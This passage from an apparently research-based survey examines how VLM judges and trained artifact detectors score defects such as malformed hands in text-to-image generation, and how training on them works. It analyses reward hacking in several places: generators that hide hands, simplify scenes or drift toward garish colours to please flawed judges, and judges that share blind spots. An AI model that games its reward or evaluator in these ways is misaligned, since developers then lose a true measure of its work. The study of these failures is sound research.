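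Suppose a generator draws well-formed hands in 60% of the pictures where hands are visible. The judge flags 80% of the malformed ones. It passes 95% of artifact-free pictures without visible hands but only 70% of those with them. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, pictures with visible hands get an average reward of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, while artifact-free pictures of the same person with hands in pockets get 0.95. The generator therefore learns to hide hands when the prompt doesn't mention them.

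A perfect judge would at first create the same incentive to leave hands out, because a hidden hand can't be malformed. Pictures with visible hands would earn 0.60 and pictures without them 1.00. That incentive would disappear once the generator learned to draw hands. With the flawed judge it remains, because pictures with flawless hands earn only 0.70, compared with 0.95 for pictures without hands.

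The same reasoning applies to crowds. If a judge wrongly reports a defect in 5% of correctly drawn people, independently for each person, it passes 95% of defect-free portraits of one person but only about 60% of defect-free pictures of ten people. A separate reward for following the prompt would help when the prompt asks for a crowd or visible hands, but it would do little for the many prompts that don't specify these details.

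### Do VLM scores rank artifacts as people do?

Judges used for training usually give scores rather than a yes or no. Whether training favors clean or defective images then depends on the gap between their average scores, and in practice on how well the judge ranks images. That ranking can be checked against the human ratings in ImagenWorld.

Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, then did the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of that person. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two sets of ratings put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

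| Criterion | Between people | Between the VLM and people | Average difference of VLM from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

Artifacts were the only criterion on which the VLM agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and the only one it judged too leniently. The researchers say it gave too little weight to flaws such as unreadable text and glitches at boundaries.

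If the VLM rated every image 0.06 too high, training would be unaffected, because subtracting the group average would remove the error. But if the VLM is lenient because it misses some defects entirely, images with those defects gain an advantage over images with defects it detects.

The correlation of 0.59 probably also overstates how useful the scores would be for training. The images came from 14 models of very different quality, and it is easier to rank a bad generator's image below a good generator's than to rank two images from the same generator. For overall quality on text-to-image prompts, the correlation between the VLM and people was 0.81 for images from Infinity, a fairly weak generator, but only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, the strongest. People also agreed less with each other about GPT-Image-1. So a VLM's scores may become less informative as a generator improves and its defects become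 fewer and smaller.

### Eight existing rewards on 202 pairs

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested rewards directly on artifacts, using 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one image that people judged clean and one they judged defective, both for the same prompt. For each pair, a reward got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. The last row is the reward they built for this purpose.

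| Reward | What it is meant to measure | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | People's preferences | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | People's preferences | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| MANIQA | Technical image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| DeQA | Technical image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
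| GDino | Presence of the requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| UnifiedReward | General quality, scored by a VLM | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ArtifactReward | Absence of artifacts | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs and no ties, guessing would score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95 out of 100 tests. HPS and DeQA were therefore no better than guessing. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse than guessing, so they favour the defective image, like the second reward in the example above. Hong and colleagues published scores for four of the pairs, and HPS preferred the defective image in all four.

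It isn't clear why a reward model would score defective images above clean ones, but the training method may be one reason. Many methods add random noise during generation so that the images for a prompt differ enough to compare. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), adding too much leaves noise in the finished image, which a reward model may score as if it were fine texture.

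The ties make GDino and ORM look worse than they are. GDino gave both images the same score in 71% of the pairs. When it scored one higher, it was right 78% of the time, nearly as often as ArtifactReward. The same is true of UnifiedReward. A tie gives the generator no information, but it does less harm than a higher score for the wrong image.

The bell-curve model used earlier for ArtifactLens can convert these accuracies into J. If each reward used its best threshold, an accuracy of 0.53 would correspond to a J of about 0.04, 0.68 to about 0.26, and 0.80 to about 0.45. By this rough conversion, even ImageReward, the best of the eight existing rewards, would barely outweigh an opposing preference of 0.2.

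### What training on these rewards did

Hong and colleagues then trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, an open model that interprets and generates images. The reward in each run was HPS, GDino, ORM, or a combination of HPS and GDino. Each run raised the reward it was trained on but made limited gains on measures of other qualities.

The rewards also changed the look of the images in recognisable ways. HPS led to vivid colours, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds, often so saturated that the images looked unreal. GDino and ORM led to simple, less varied scenes centred on the requested objects. This simplification is consistent with the idea that a generator will change its compositions to suit a judge, although neither GDino nor ORM was meant to penalise artifacts.

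Structural defects appeared in all four settings. The published examples include tennis rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers call this a blind spot shared by current rewards and a form of reward hacking.

The evidence that these rewards failed to remove artifacts is stronger than the evidence that they caused them. Janus-Pro is a fairly weak generator, and its images had many defects before training. On the benchmark EvalAlign, which uses a VLM to rate how faithful images are to reality, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.87 before training and between 0.85 and 0.90 after training with the four settings. This still counts as reward hacking, because the definition used here includes cases where the reward rises while quality stays the same. However, the garish colours are the only defect that training clearly added.

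The researchers also tracked artifacts throughout training and found that none of the rewards effectively reduced them. They measured the artifacts with ArtifactReward, so the finding is only as reliable as that model.

### How ArtifactReward works

ArtifactReward is the small open VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a carefully chosen prompt. It doesn't use the model's written answer. The prompt asks whether the image contains artifacts, and the score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

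score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

An image scores 0.9 if the model assigns "no" nine times the probability of "yes". In the earlier example, the mangled hand would score 0.60 and the sound hand 0.90, even though the model would write "no" for both.

The first version of the prompt simply asked whether the image had any unrealistic-looking artifacts. Hong and colleagues improved it automatically with a small set of labelled images:

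1. The program finds images that the current prompt gets wrong, such as a defective image for which "yes" has a probability below 0.5.
2. A language model comments on a sample of these errors and rewrites the prompt to address them.
3. The program scores every version by how much probability it gives to the correct labels.
4. It keeps the best few versions and repeats the process.

One resulting prompt tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects, blending errors and other anomalies, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

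The accuracy of 0.80 is surprisingly high, because the same VLM flagged fewer than 1% of the defective images when Burgess and colleagues used it zero-shot. The images and prompts differed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from using probabilities. But the result suggests that the model's written answers leave out a lot of useful information.

### Were the tuning and test images separate?

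Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the images for choosing the prompt separate from the 202 test pairs. If they used the same images for both, the 0.80 accuracy is probably too high. If the program tried 100 prompts that all had a true accuracy of 0.75 and made independent errors, the luckiest would score about 0.83 on 202 pairs. The real effect would be smaller because similar prompts make similar errors, and because the program chose prompts by their probabilities, not by their accuracy on pairs. The possible overlap is still a reason to treat 0.80 as an upper estimate.

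The comparison with the other rewards is also uneven. None of the eight was tuned on these images, and most measure something else. Their low scores show that developers can't rely on them to penalise artifacts, but not that ArtifactReward would beat another VLM with a prompt tuned in the same way.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole result. A prompt can memorise far less about images than model weights can, and none of the eight existing rewards came close to 0.80. A test on new images from a different generator would settle the question with little effort.

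### Training with ArtifactReward

To test whether ArtifactReward improved the generator, Hong and colleagues repeated each training run with it added. They also tried it with T2I-R1, an existing training recipe that combines several rewards. The table gives results for the larger Janus-Pro on the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o rates the images. Each cell shows the score without ArtifactReward and then with it.

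| Other rewards | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | 0.47, then 0.66 | 0.65, then 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.52, then 0.63 | 0.54, then 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.58, then 0.64 | 0.60, then 0.58 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.57, then 0.65 | 0.68, then 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.59, then 0.65 | 0.67, then 0.60 |
| No training | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Realism rose in all five cases, and aesthetic quality fell in four. The match with the prompt changed little, by at most 0.03. HPS and GDino on their own had made the pictures less realistic than the untrained model's, but adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than the untrained model's.

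The effect mostly had the same direction on two other benchmarks, but its size differed. On EvalAlign, the larger model's scores rose by between 6% and 25%. Two of the five EvalAlign comparisons have the same pair of figures, 0.8956 and 0.9837, although they describe different training runs, so at least one pair is probably a copying error. On LMM4LMM, where specially trained models rate clarity, authenticity and appeal together, the larger model brought almost no benefit, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.006 to a gain of 0.009.

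### How much weight can these gains bear?

No person rated the images from the trained generators. All three benchmarks rely on other models for scoring, and GPT-4o, the judge for WISE, missed most defects when Burgess and colleagues used it zero-shot. The gains can still be meaningful. A judge that often misses artifacts but otherwise responds to them correctly should understate an improvement, because it overlooks many of the defects that training removed.

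However, the scores could be too high if the judge responded to something else that changed at the same time, such as colour. ArtifactReward made the pictures less saturated, and the largest gain in realism came with HPS, which had produced the most garish images. With ORM, which doesn't favour bright colours, the gain was only 0.06. GPT-4o may therefore have given higher scores for natural colours as well as correct anatomy, and the published scores don't separate the two.

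GPT-4o didn't supply the reward, which helps, but two VLMs can share the same blind spots. Bhatnagar (2026) found this in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, which compared two ways of getting correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. One was reinforcement learning with a reward from an object detector. The other was to generate 16 images with the original model and let a VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, pick the best. People and a different VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, then judged one image from each method for each of 398 prompts.

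| | VLM's pick from 16 | Image from reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct according to people | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Correct according to the VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Correct images that the VLM judge passed | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Wrong images that the VLM judge passed | 34.7% | 18.8% |

The VLM judge passed 41 of the 118 wrong picks but only 18 of the 96 wrong images from reinforcement learning. This difference was enough to hide the lead that people saw for reinforcement learning. A VLM had preferred each pick to 15 other images, so a wrong pick was likely to be wrong in a way that VLMs overlook. Two other VLM judges, one from another model family and one four times as large, made the same kind of mistake.

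These errors concerned whether a picture showed the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions, but the same reasoning applies to artifacts. Training on a VLM's scores also selects for images that a VLM rates highly, and over thousands of updates this selection could be much stronger. So when a second VLM detects fewer artifacts after training on the first VLM's scores, part of the gain may come from defects that both miss. ArtifactReward may well have reduced visible defects, and the published examples look better, but a few hundred blind comparisons by people would be stronger evidence than all three benchmarks.

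### Penalties and vetoes

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, a later paper, did show people images from its trained generators. It trained FLUX.2-dev with a reward that combined a model of people's preferences with a VLM's answers to questions about the prompt. The paper examined 205 failures and found two recurring problems. The generator added garbled text that nobody had asked for, such as strings of letters on a napkin, and it turned requested illustrations into photographic scenes.

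To prevent this, they had a VLM check for both problems during training. They first tried adding the result as another reward, so images that passed the check gained from it. They also tried a veto, which removed any positive advantage an image had from the preference reward if the check found a problem. Passing the check earned nothing. A flagged image with a preference advantage of +1.2 would drop to zero, while a flagged image at −0.5 would stay at −0.5.

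The veto worked much better than the added reward. According to Gemini 3.5 Flash, images from the generator trained with a veto beat those from the original model in 63.5% of comparisons, against 52.6% with the added reward. With PickScore as the preference reward, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. The researchers argue that an added reward gives the generator a new score to exploit, while a veto only removes the reward for a known exploit. A veto still depends on recall, since an image with a missed defect keeps its full preference reward.

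The veto also did no better than having no check, which had a win rate of 64.2%. Clean text did account for more of the generator's wins with the veto (9%) than without it (3%). The best version averaged the weights of the two generators and won 66.0% of comparisons.

In blind votes by people on a public leaderboard, that combined version scored 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original FLUX.2-dev. These votes are much stronger evidence of a real improvement than a VLM's ratings, but they measure overall preference. The version trained without any check scored 1,190, and the 12-point gap between it and the combined version is within the margin of error. The votes therefore don't show whether the checks reduced the number of artifacts that people see.

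## Can detectors trained on human labels supply the missing signal?

Detectors trained on human labels can partly supply the missing signal. They were better than the VLMs of their time at finding the defects they had learned, and in three experiments people preferred the images generators made after training with such a signal. But the detectors lose accuracy on other datasets, some flag well-drawn hands, and a generator can get a good score by hiding a hand instead of drawing it correctly.

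### Detectors that mark the place

An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence. Wang, Zhang and Zhang trained two such detectors, together called HADM, on 33,374 images from their Human Artifact Dataset. One detects badly drawn body parts and the other detects missing or extra ones. An image's score is the highest confidence among its boxes.

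The HADM paper compared its detector with GPT-4o and two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.6 and Llama 3.2. The VLMs rated the worst body error in each image from 1 to 5. The measure was the chance that a random defective image gets a worse score than a random sound one, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o and LLaVA did fairly well on images from DALL-E 2 but fell to nearly 50% on more advanced generators. HADM did much better overall. Showing GPT-4o four images with the defects highlighted didn't help, although ten retrieved examples helped it a lot in ArtifactLens.

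Hints about location didn't help GPT-4o either. The researchers drew boxes on a picture of two people, one of whom had three arms and a distorted hand. GPT-4o had found nothing wrong before, but it now reported a defect in every box, including two around the better-drawn arm and hand of the other person. For the box around the three arms, it reported a misshapen hand but not the extra arm.

HADM detects malformed hands more reliably than any other defect, as measured by average precision. This metric summarises precision across all confidence thresholds and counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the annotators' box by at least half. HADM scored 74.5% for malformed hands, 28.1% for malformed legs, 37.5% for extra legs and 21.0% for missing legs. VLMs also overlook missing parts more often than extra ones.

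A detector can also classify every pixel. In *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) built ViT-HD by replacing the language model in Qwen2-VL with a small network that outputs a mask. They trained it on 4,000 of the 4,700 images in their Distortion-5K collection, where a pixel counts as distorted if at least two of three annotators outlined it. Training the model to classify patches of 14 by 14 pixels first, and then single pixels, raised its pixel F1 to 0.899, from 0.716 with pixel training alone.

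ViT-HD's F1 of 0.899 seems to be an average of the F1 for distorted pixels and the F1 for normal ones, which are far more common and easier to get right. U-Net, a basic network, scored 0.501 for F1 and 0.492 for overlap, about what such averages would be if it found almost no distorted pixels and got nearly all the normal ones right. If ViT-HD's score is also an average, its F1 for distorted pixels alone is about 0.80, which is still good.

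For whole images, ViT-HD had an F1 of 0.884. The original Qwen2-VL scored 0.829 by flagging almost every image, so the difference in F1 understates ViT-HD's advantage. ViT-HD's precision and recall imply a J of about 0.5, compared with about zero for Qwen2-VL. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.405 and a precision of 0.481. ViT-HD flags an image if it marks any pixel as distorted, so requiring a minimum distorted area might reduce its false alarms.

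Ma and colleagues conclude that recognising distortion is a purely visual task, in which a language model doesn't help. Yang, Zhen and colleagues (2024) instead built their system, *HEIE*, on the open VLM InternVL. It describes the image, names suspicious regions, and then produces a heatmap, an explanation and a score. They trained it on the human marks in RichHF-18K and AbHuman. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the training data after seeing the marked areas circled in red.

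HEIE barely improved on the simpler predictor that Liang and colleagues had trained on RichHF-18K. The correlation between predictions and human annotations rose from 0.556 to 0.574 for heatmaps and from 0.693 to 0.697 for plausibility scores. Without the written reasoning, HEIE's heatmap correlation was 0.553, so the language model helped slightly. People rated HEIE's explanations at 4.35 on average, against 4.08 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.00 for GPT-4o.

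A more useful result is that the trained VLM's scores matched people's scores much better when a small network calculated them from the model's internal state than when the model wrote them as text. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.22, respectively. As with ArtifactReward, the written answer left out much of the information in that internal state.

### MagicAssessor

MagicAssessor keeps the ordinary form of a VLM and changes its training. Wang, Hu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and first had it imitate worked examples, which GPT-4o had written from the annotators' descriptions of defects. They then used reinforcement learning on the labels in MagicData340K, with the reward

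R = c × (8f + 4a + 2t + s).

Here f is 1 if the answer has the right format, and a is 1 if it correctly calls the image normal or defective. The terms t and s, between 0 and 1, measure whether the answer names the right category and narrower type. The factor c is 0 if the written reasoning contradicts the verdict, so a right answer with unrelated reasoning scores 0.

The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes half of the test images have an artifact.

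| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MagicAssessor | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

MagicAssessor's F1 is only slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its estimated J is almost three times as high. Gemini flagged 80% of the defective images and, by the same estimate, about 63% of the sound ones. Measured by J, training on human labels made a much bigger difference here than prompts and examples did in ArtifactLens.

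Imitation provided most of the gain. The version without reinforcement learning had an F1 of 0.71 on the yes-or-no question, slightly higher than the full version's. Reinforcement learning mainly helped with naming the defect, raising the average F1 over the four main categories from 0.43 to 0.53.

The detector is still weak outside anatomy. Its F1 was 0.73 for human anatomy, 0.62 for animals, 0.41 for interactions and 0.35 for object shape. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the low object-shape score to the variety of objects, and say that the model confuses overlapping things with areas of low image quality.

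### Making the defects on purpose

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers create defects whose location and type they already know. *HandEval* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used HandRefiner, a tool for repairing malformed hands, but lowered its control strength so that it spoiled the hands in real photographs. This produced 24,066 pairs of good and bad hands in similar poses without manual labelling.

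They trained a VLM on these pairs, with the positions of the finger joints as an extra input. Like ArtifactReward, it calculates a score from 1 to 5 using the probabilities of its two possible answers, here "good" and "bad".

Eight experts rated the hands in 100 images from ten generators. The rank correlation between HandEval's scores and their ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for DeQA-Score, the best existing image-quality measure in the comparison, and 0.06 for the preference model HPSv2. Wang, Peng and colleagues didn't compare HandEval with a general-purpose VLM such as GPT-4o.

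Every good hand in the training data is a real photograph and every bad one comes from the same repainting tool, so the model could have learned to recognise that tool's traces. Its correlation with experts on fully generated hands shows that it learned more than these traces.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *See and Fix the Flaws*, reduce this risk by having one generator make both versions. Their system, ArtiAgent, works in four steps:

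1. It finds the objects in a real photograph and their parts, such as a dog and its paws.
2. It chooses a defect, which can be a duplicated, missing or distorted part, or two objects fused together.
3. The generator FLUX.1-dev reconstructs the photograph. While it does so, the program replaces the information for certain patches with that of others. To add a paw, for example, it gives an area beside the real paw the paw's own information.
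4. A VLM compares the result with the original, discards failed attempts and describes the defect.

The clean image in each pair is also a reconstruction, so a model can't distinguish the two by whether they look generated. Park and colleagues made 100,000 images this way.

To choose how strongly to inject the defects, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 examples at each of four settings. They tested it on ArtiBench, their collection of 1,000 labelled images from generators such as Qwen-Image and Google's Nano Banana. The best setting gave 58.6% accuracy on the yes-or-no question, which is weak, but the training set was only 1% the size of the full set of images they made. Weaker injection did worse because many defects failed to appear, and stronger injection did worse because it spoiled the whole image.

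### False alarms on well-drawn hands

Nearly all the hands in older collections of generated images are malformed, so a detector can score well by flagging every hand. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DiffDoctor* that detectors trained on such data do this, and that the test sets don't reveal it because they also contain few well-formed hands. Wang, Hu and colleagues described the same shortcut and trained MagicAssessor on extra images with correct hands to prevent it.

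DiffDoctor's detector estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an artifact. The table shows how its average squared error, in percent, changed as the researchers added training data.

| Training data | Error on photographs | Error on difficult generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RichHF-18K labels | 0.979 | 1.601 |
| Photographs added | 0.029 | 1.167 |
| 2,000 difficult generated images added | 0.003 | 0.504 |
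| Automatically labelled images added, for over a million in total | 0.002 | 0.337 |

Adding photographs to the training data removed 97% of the error on photographs but only 27% of the error on generated images. The detector apparently learned that photographs are free of artifacts without learning what a good generated hand looks like, which testing on photographs alone would not have shown.

The 2,000 difficult images improved the detector most. To collect them, the researchers looked for categories where the detector was suspiciously confident, made new images in those categories with better generators, and had people label the hard cases. Missed defects, measured separately, hardly changed throughout, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

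Detectors trained only on generated images can also falsely mark defects in photographs. Wang, Zhang and Zhang ran HADM and the detector from HumanRefiner, the project behind AbHuman, on 600 portraits of real people. HumanRefiner's detector marked an average of 13.7 defects per portrait, more than on any of the generated sets. HADM, whose training included photographs with no defect boxes, marked an average of 0.11. Portraits are an easy test for HADM because they show few hands, but this doesn't explain the other detector's false detections.

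HADM's few mistakes included misjudging a hand in a black-and-white photograph and labeling Wolverine's claw as an extra hand. The researchers strongly advise against using it on photographs of real people, whose bodies may differ from the norm for medical or other reasons.

### New generators and other datasets

HADM's accuracy varies widely between generators, even though its training data included images from all four generators tested. For badly drawn body parts, its average precision was 70.7% on DALL-E 2 but 17.4% on the newer DALL-E 3. Better generators make fewer and subtler errors, so a larger share of cases are ambiguous. Some of HADM's apparent false positives were real defects that annotators had missed, so the low figures partly reflect gaps in the labels.

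HADM marked 9.98 defects per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.36 for Sana and 0.45 for FLUX.1-dev, all generators it was not trained on. The order is sensible, but nobody labelled these images, so the low count for FLUX.1-dev could mean either that it makes few errors or that HADM misses them.

Two detectors can rank generators in opposite orders. Ma and colleagues ran ViT-HD on images from four generators. It found distortions in fewer than half of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the best of the four, and in more than half of those from FLUX.1-dev. MagicAssessor gave the opposite order on a different set of prompts about people, passing 46% of FLUX.1-dev's images and 39% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. FLUX.1-dev also did better in the human labels in MagicData340K, although those cover all kinds of pictures, not only people. An expert who reviewed 50 of ViT-HD's results for each generator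 judged nearly 80% correct, but an error rate of 20% is enough to reverse a close ranking.

Detectors are also less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on. When Yang and colleagues trained HEIE on RichHF-18K and tested it on AbHuman, its heatmap correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.68 when it was trained on AbHuman. Its correlation on RichHF-18K fell from 0.57 to 0.43 when it was trained on AbHuman instead. HADM had a similar problem in the ArtifactLens comparison. Some of this loss comes from datasets defining defects differently, so retraining on newer images wouldn't remove all of it.

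The VLMs in these comparisons are also out of date. In tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Du and colleagues, the best newer VLMs located defects about as well as specialised detectors, or better. So the older results don't show that a trained detector is still more accurate than the best VLM, although it may need much less compute.

### What people thought of the improved images

Unlike the ArtifactReward experiments, several of these projects had people judge the generator's images.

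| Signal and generator | How training used the signal | Who judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RichHF-18K predictor, Muse | Chose images for further training | 6 people, 100 prompts | New version better in 52% of comparisons, equal in 31%, worse in 17% |
| HADM, SDXL | Labelled defects in the training captions | 15 people, 200 pairs | New version better in 55%, equal in 6%, worse in 39% |
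| HandEval, SDXL | Added a penalty for bad hands | People's votes for the best hands | 57% for the new version, 24% for the same method without HandEval, 19% for SDXL |

Liang and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, on Google's generator Muse. They had it make eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the best one if its predicted plausibility was above a threshold, and trained Muse further on those images. The predictor was trained on images from Stable Diffusion variants, which work differently from Muse, so its predictions carried over to another kind of generator. The researchers didn't compare the result with a version trained on randomly chosen images, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

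Wang, Zhang and Zhang used HADM to find suspected defects in images generated by SDXL, then added phrases such as "weird hand" to the captions of the flagged images. They trained SDXL further on these images and captions so that users could put the same phrases in a negative prompt to avoid the defects. Putting the phrases in the ordinary prompt produced more defects, so the model had learned to associate the two. People preferred the retrained model's images to those of the original SDXL by a fairly modest margin.

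The HandEval experiment is the most convincing of the three because it isolates the detector's contribution. The base method, Concept Slider, steers SDXL away from "poorly drawn hand" and towards "realistic hand" using text alone. Wang, Peng and colleagues added a penalty equal to the squared difference between HandEval's score and the maximum of 5. The method's share of votes for the best hands rose from 24% to 57%, and its average HandEval score rose from 2.73 to 3.66. The comparison covered only 40 images per model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

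*SynArtifact* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used a VLM trained to classify artifacts to give feedback to a generator, and also reports a positive result from a user study. None of these studies used a 2026 generator, whose remaining defects are probably harder to detect.

DiffDoctor gives the generator more detailed feedback than a single score. An ordinary reward tells the training program that an image is bad, and the program has to discover the reason by comparing many images. DiffDoctor's map shows that the problem is in the left hand, for example. The quantity to minimise is

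loss = (1/N) × Σ C(i, j),

where C(i, j) is the artifact confidence at a pixel and the sum covers the N pixels that a threshold selects. Because the detector is a neural network, the program can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the loss, and trace that back to the generator's weights. Wang, Chen and colleagues report fewer artifacts on new prompts after training on 3,000 prompts.

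The same direct connection makes the detector easier to fool. Training favors whatever change lowers the detector's confidence most, which may not make the hand look right to a person. The researchers found that too much training degraded the images, which they compare to reward hacking. Their remedies are to stop early and to keep training the generator on real images at the same time.

### Repairing or choosing images instead

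A developer can also use a detector without retraining the generator. Liang and colleagues turned their predicted heatmaps into masks, used Muse to repaint the masked areas several times, and kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility. They show a few successful examples but don't report an overall success rate. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that combines detection, reasoning and repainting. It also introduces a collection of 6,000 images with 27,000 marked artifacts.

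Park and colleagues offer both repair and selection. For repair, a VLM trained on ArtiAgent's images finds the defect, writes a caption for a correct version, and checks the repainted result. If the VLM can't detect a certain kind of defect, it will miss it both when looking for defects to repair and when checking the result.

For selection, they train a separate scorer on the clean and defective pairs. It learns to make

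1 / (1 + exp(−(s_clean − s_defective)))

as large as possible, where s is the score of each image. This expression is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the clean image pulls ahead. The program then generates more and more images for a prompt, doubling the number each round, and keeps the one with the highest score. The generator's weights stay the same, so it can't learn to exploit the scorer. But picking the best of many images still favours those whose defects the scorer overlooks, as Bhatnagar found with VLMs.

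### Avoiding defects or hiding them

The clearest evidence of hiding comes from a repair experiment with HADM. Wang, Zhang and Zhang had an image model repaint a malformed hand 20 times and planned to keep the version with the lowest artifact score, but this often gave poor results. In some of the lowest-scoring versions, the hand was hidden behind something or replaced by another object, so HADM had little or nothing to flag.

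They chose the version whose score was closest to half the original's. If the malformed hand had scored 0.90, they would keep a version near 0.45. This rule rejects most versions that hide the hand, but it also rejects the best repairs. A perfect new hand scoring 0.05 would lose to a mediocre one scoring 0.40. Choosing the lowest-scoring version in which the hand is still visible would avoid this problem.

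Training a generator on HADM's scores would give it far more chances to find the same loophole.

Even without such training, generators leave out difficult parts. When Wang, Hu and colleagues used MagicAssessor to compare generators, some produced images with people's hands hidden or the subject missing altogether. They added a reminder to each prompt and had a VLM check that the main subject was present, counting its absence as an artifact. This check detects a missing person, but probably not hands hidden in pockets.

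Safe compositions raise the score in the same way. FLUX.1-dev scored higher than the newer Seedream 3.0 and Qwen-Image, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to generate stable, common poses. Seedream's richer pictures gave it more chances to make a mistake. The researchers propose training generators against MagicAssessor but did not try it. Such training could push a generator further towards common poses.

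Human votes don't always reveal when a model hides body parts, because the result depends on what voters are asked. In the HADM study, people chose the image with fewer or milder body errors, so an image of a person with hidden hands could win easily. The researchers also kept only pairs with large, clearly identifiable people, so the study couldn't show whether people had become smaller or less common. In the HandEval study, the prompts specified hands and people voted for the best ones, so hiding them would have been a poor strategy. The large gain in that study suggests that the model learned to draw better hands.

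HandEval's training penalty could still encourage the generator to hide hands on other prompts. A separate program has to find the hands before HandEval can score them. If images without a detectable hand are excluded from the calculation, the generator is penalized no more for hiding a hand than for drawing it perfectly.

Labels for missing parts offer some protection. Both HADM and ArtiAgent treat a missing limb as a defect unless the pose or the scene could be hiding it. That exception is necessary because people in real photographs often have their hands out of view, but it means a generator could still avoid a penalty by hiding hands. Counting the visible hands in images generated from the same prompts before and after training would show whether this happens. Neither the HADM nor the HandEval study reports such a count.
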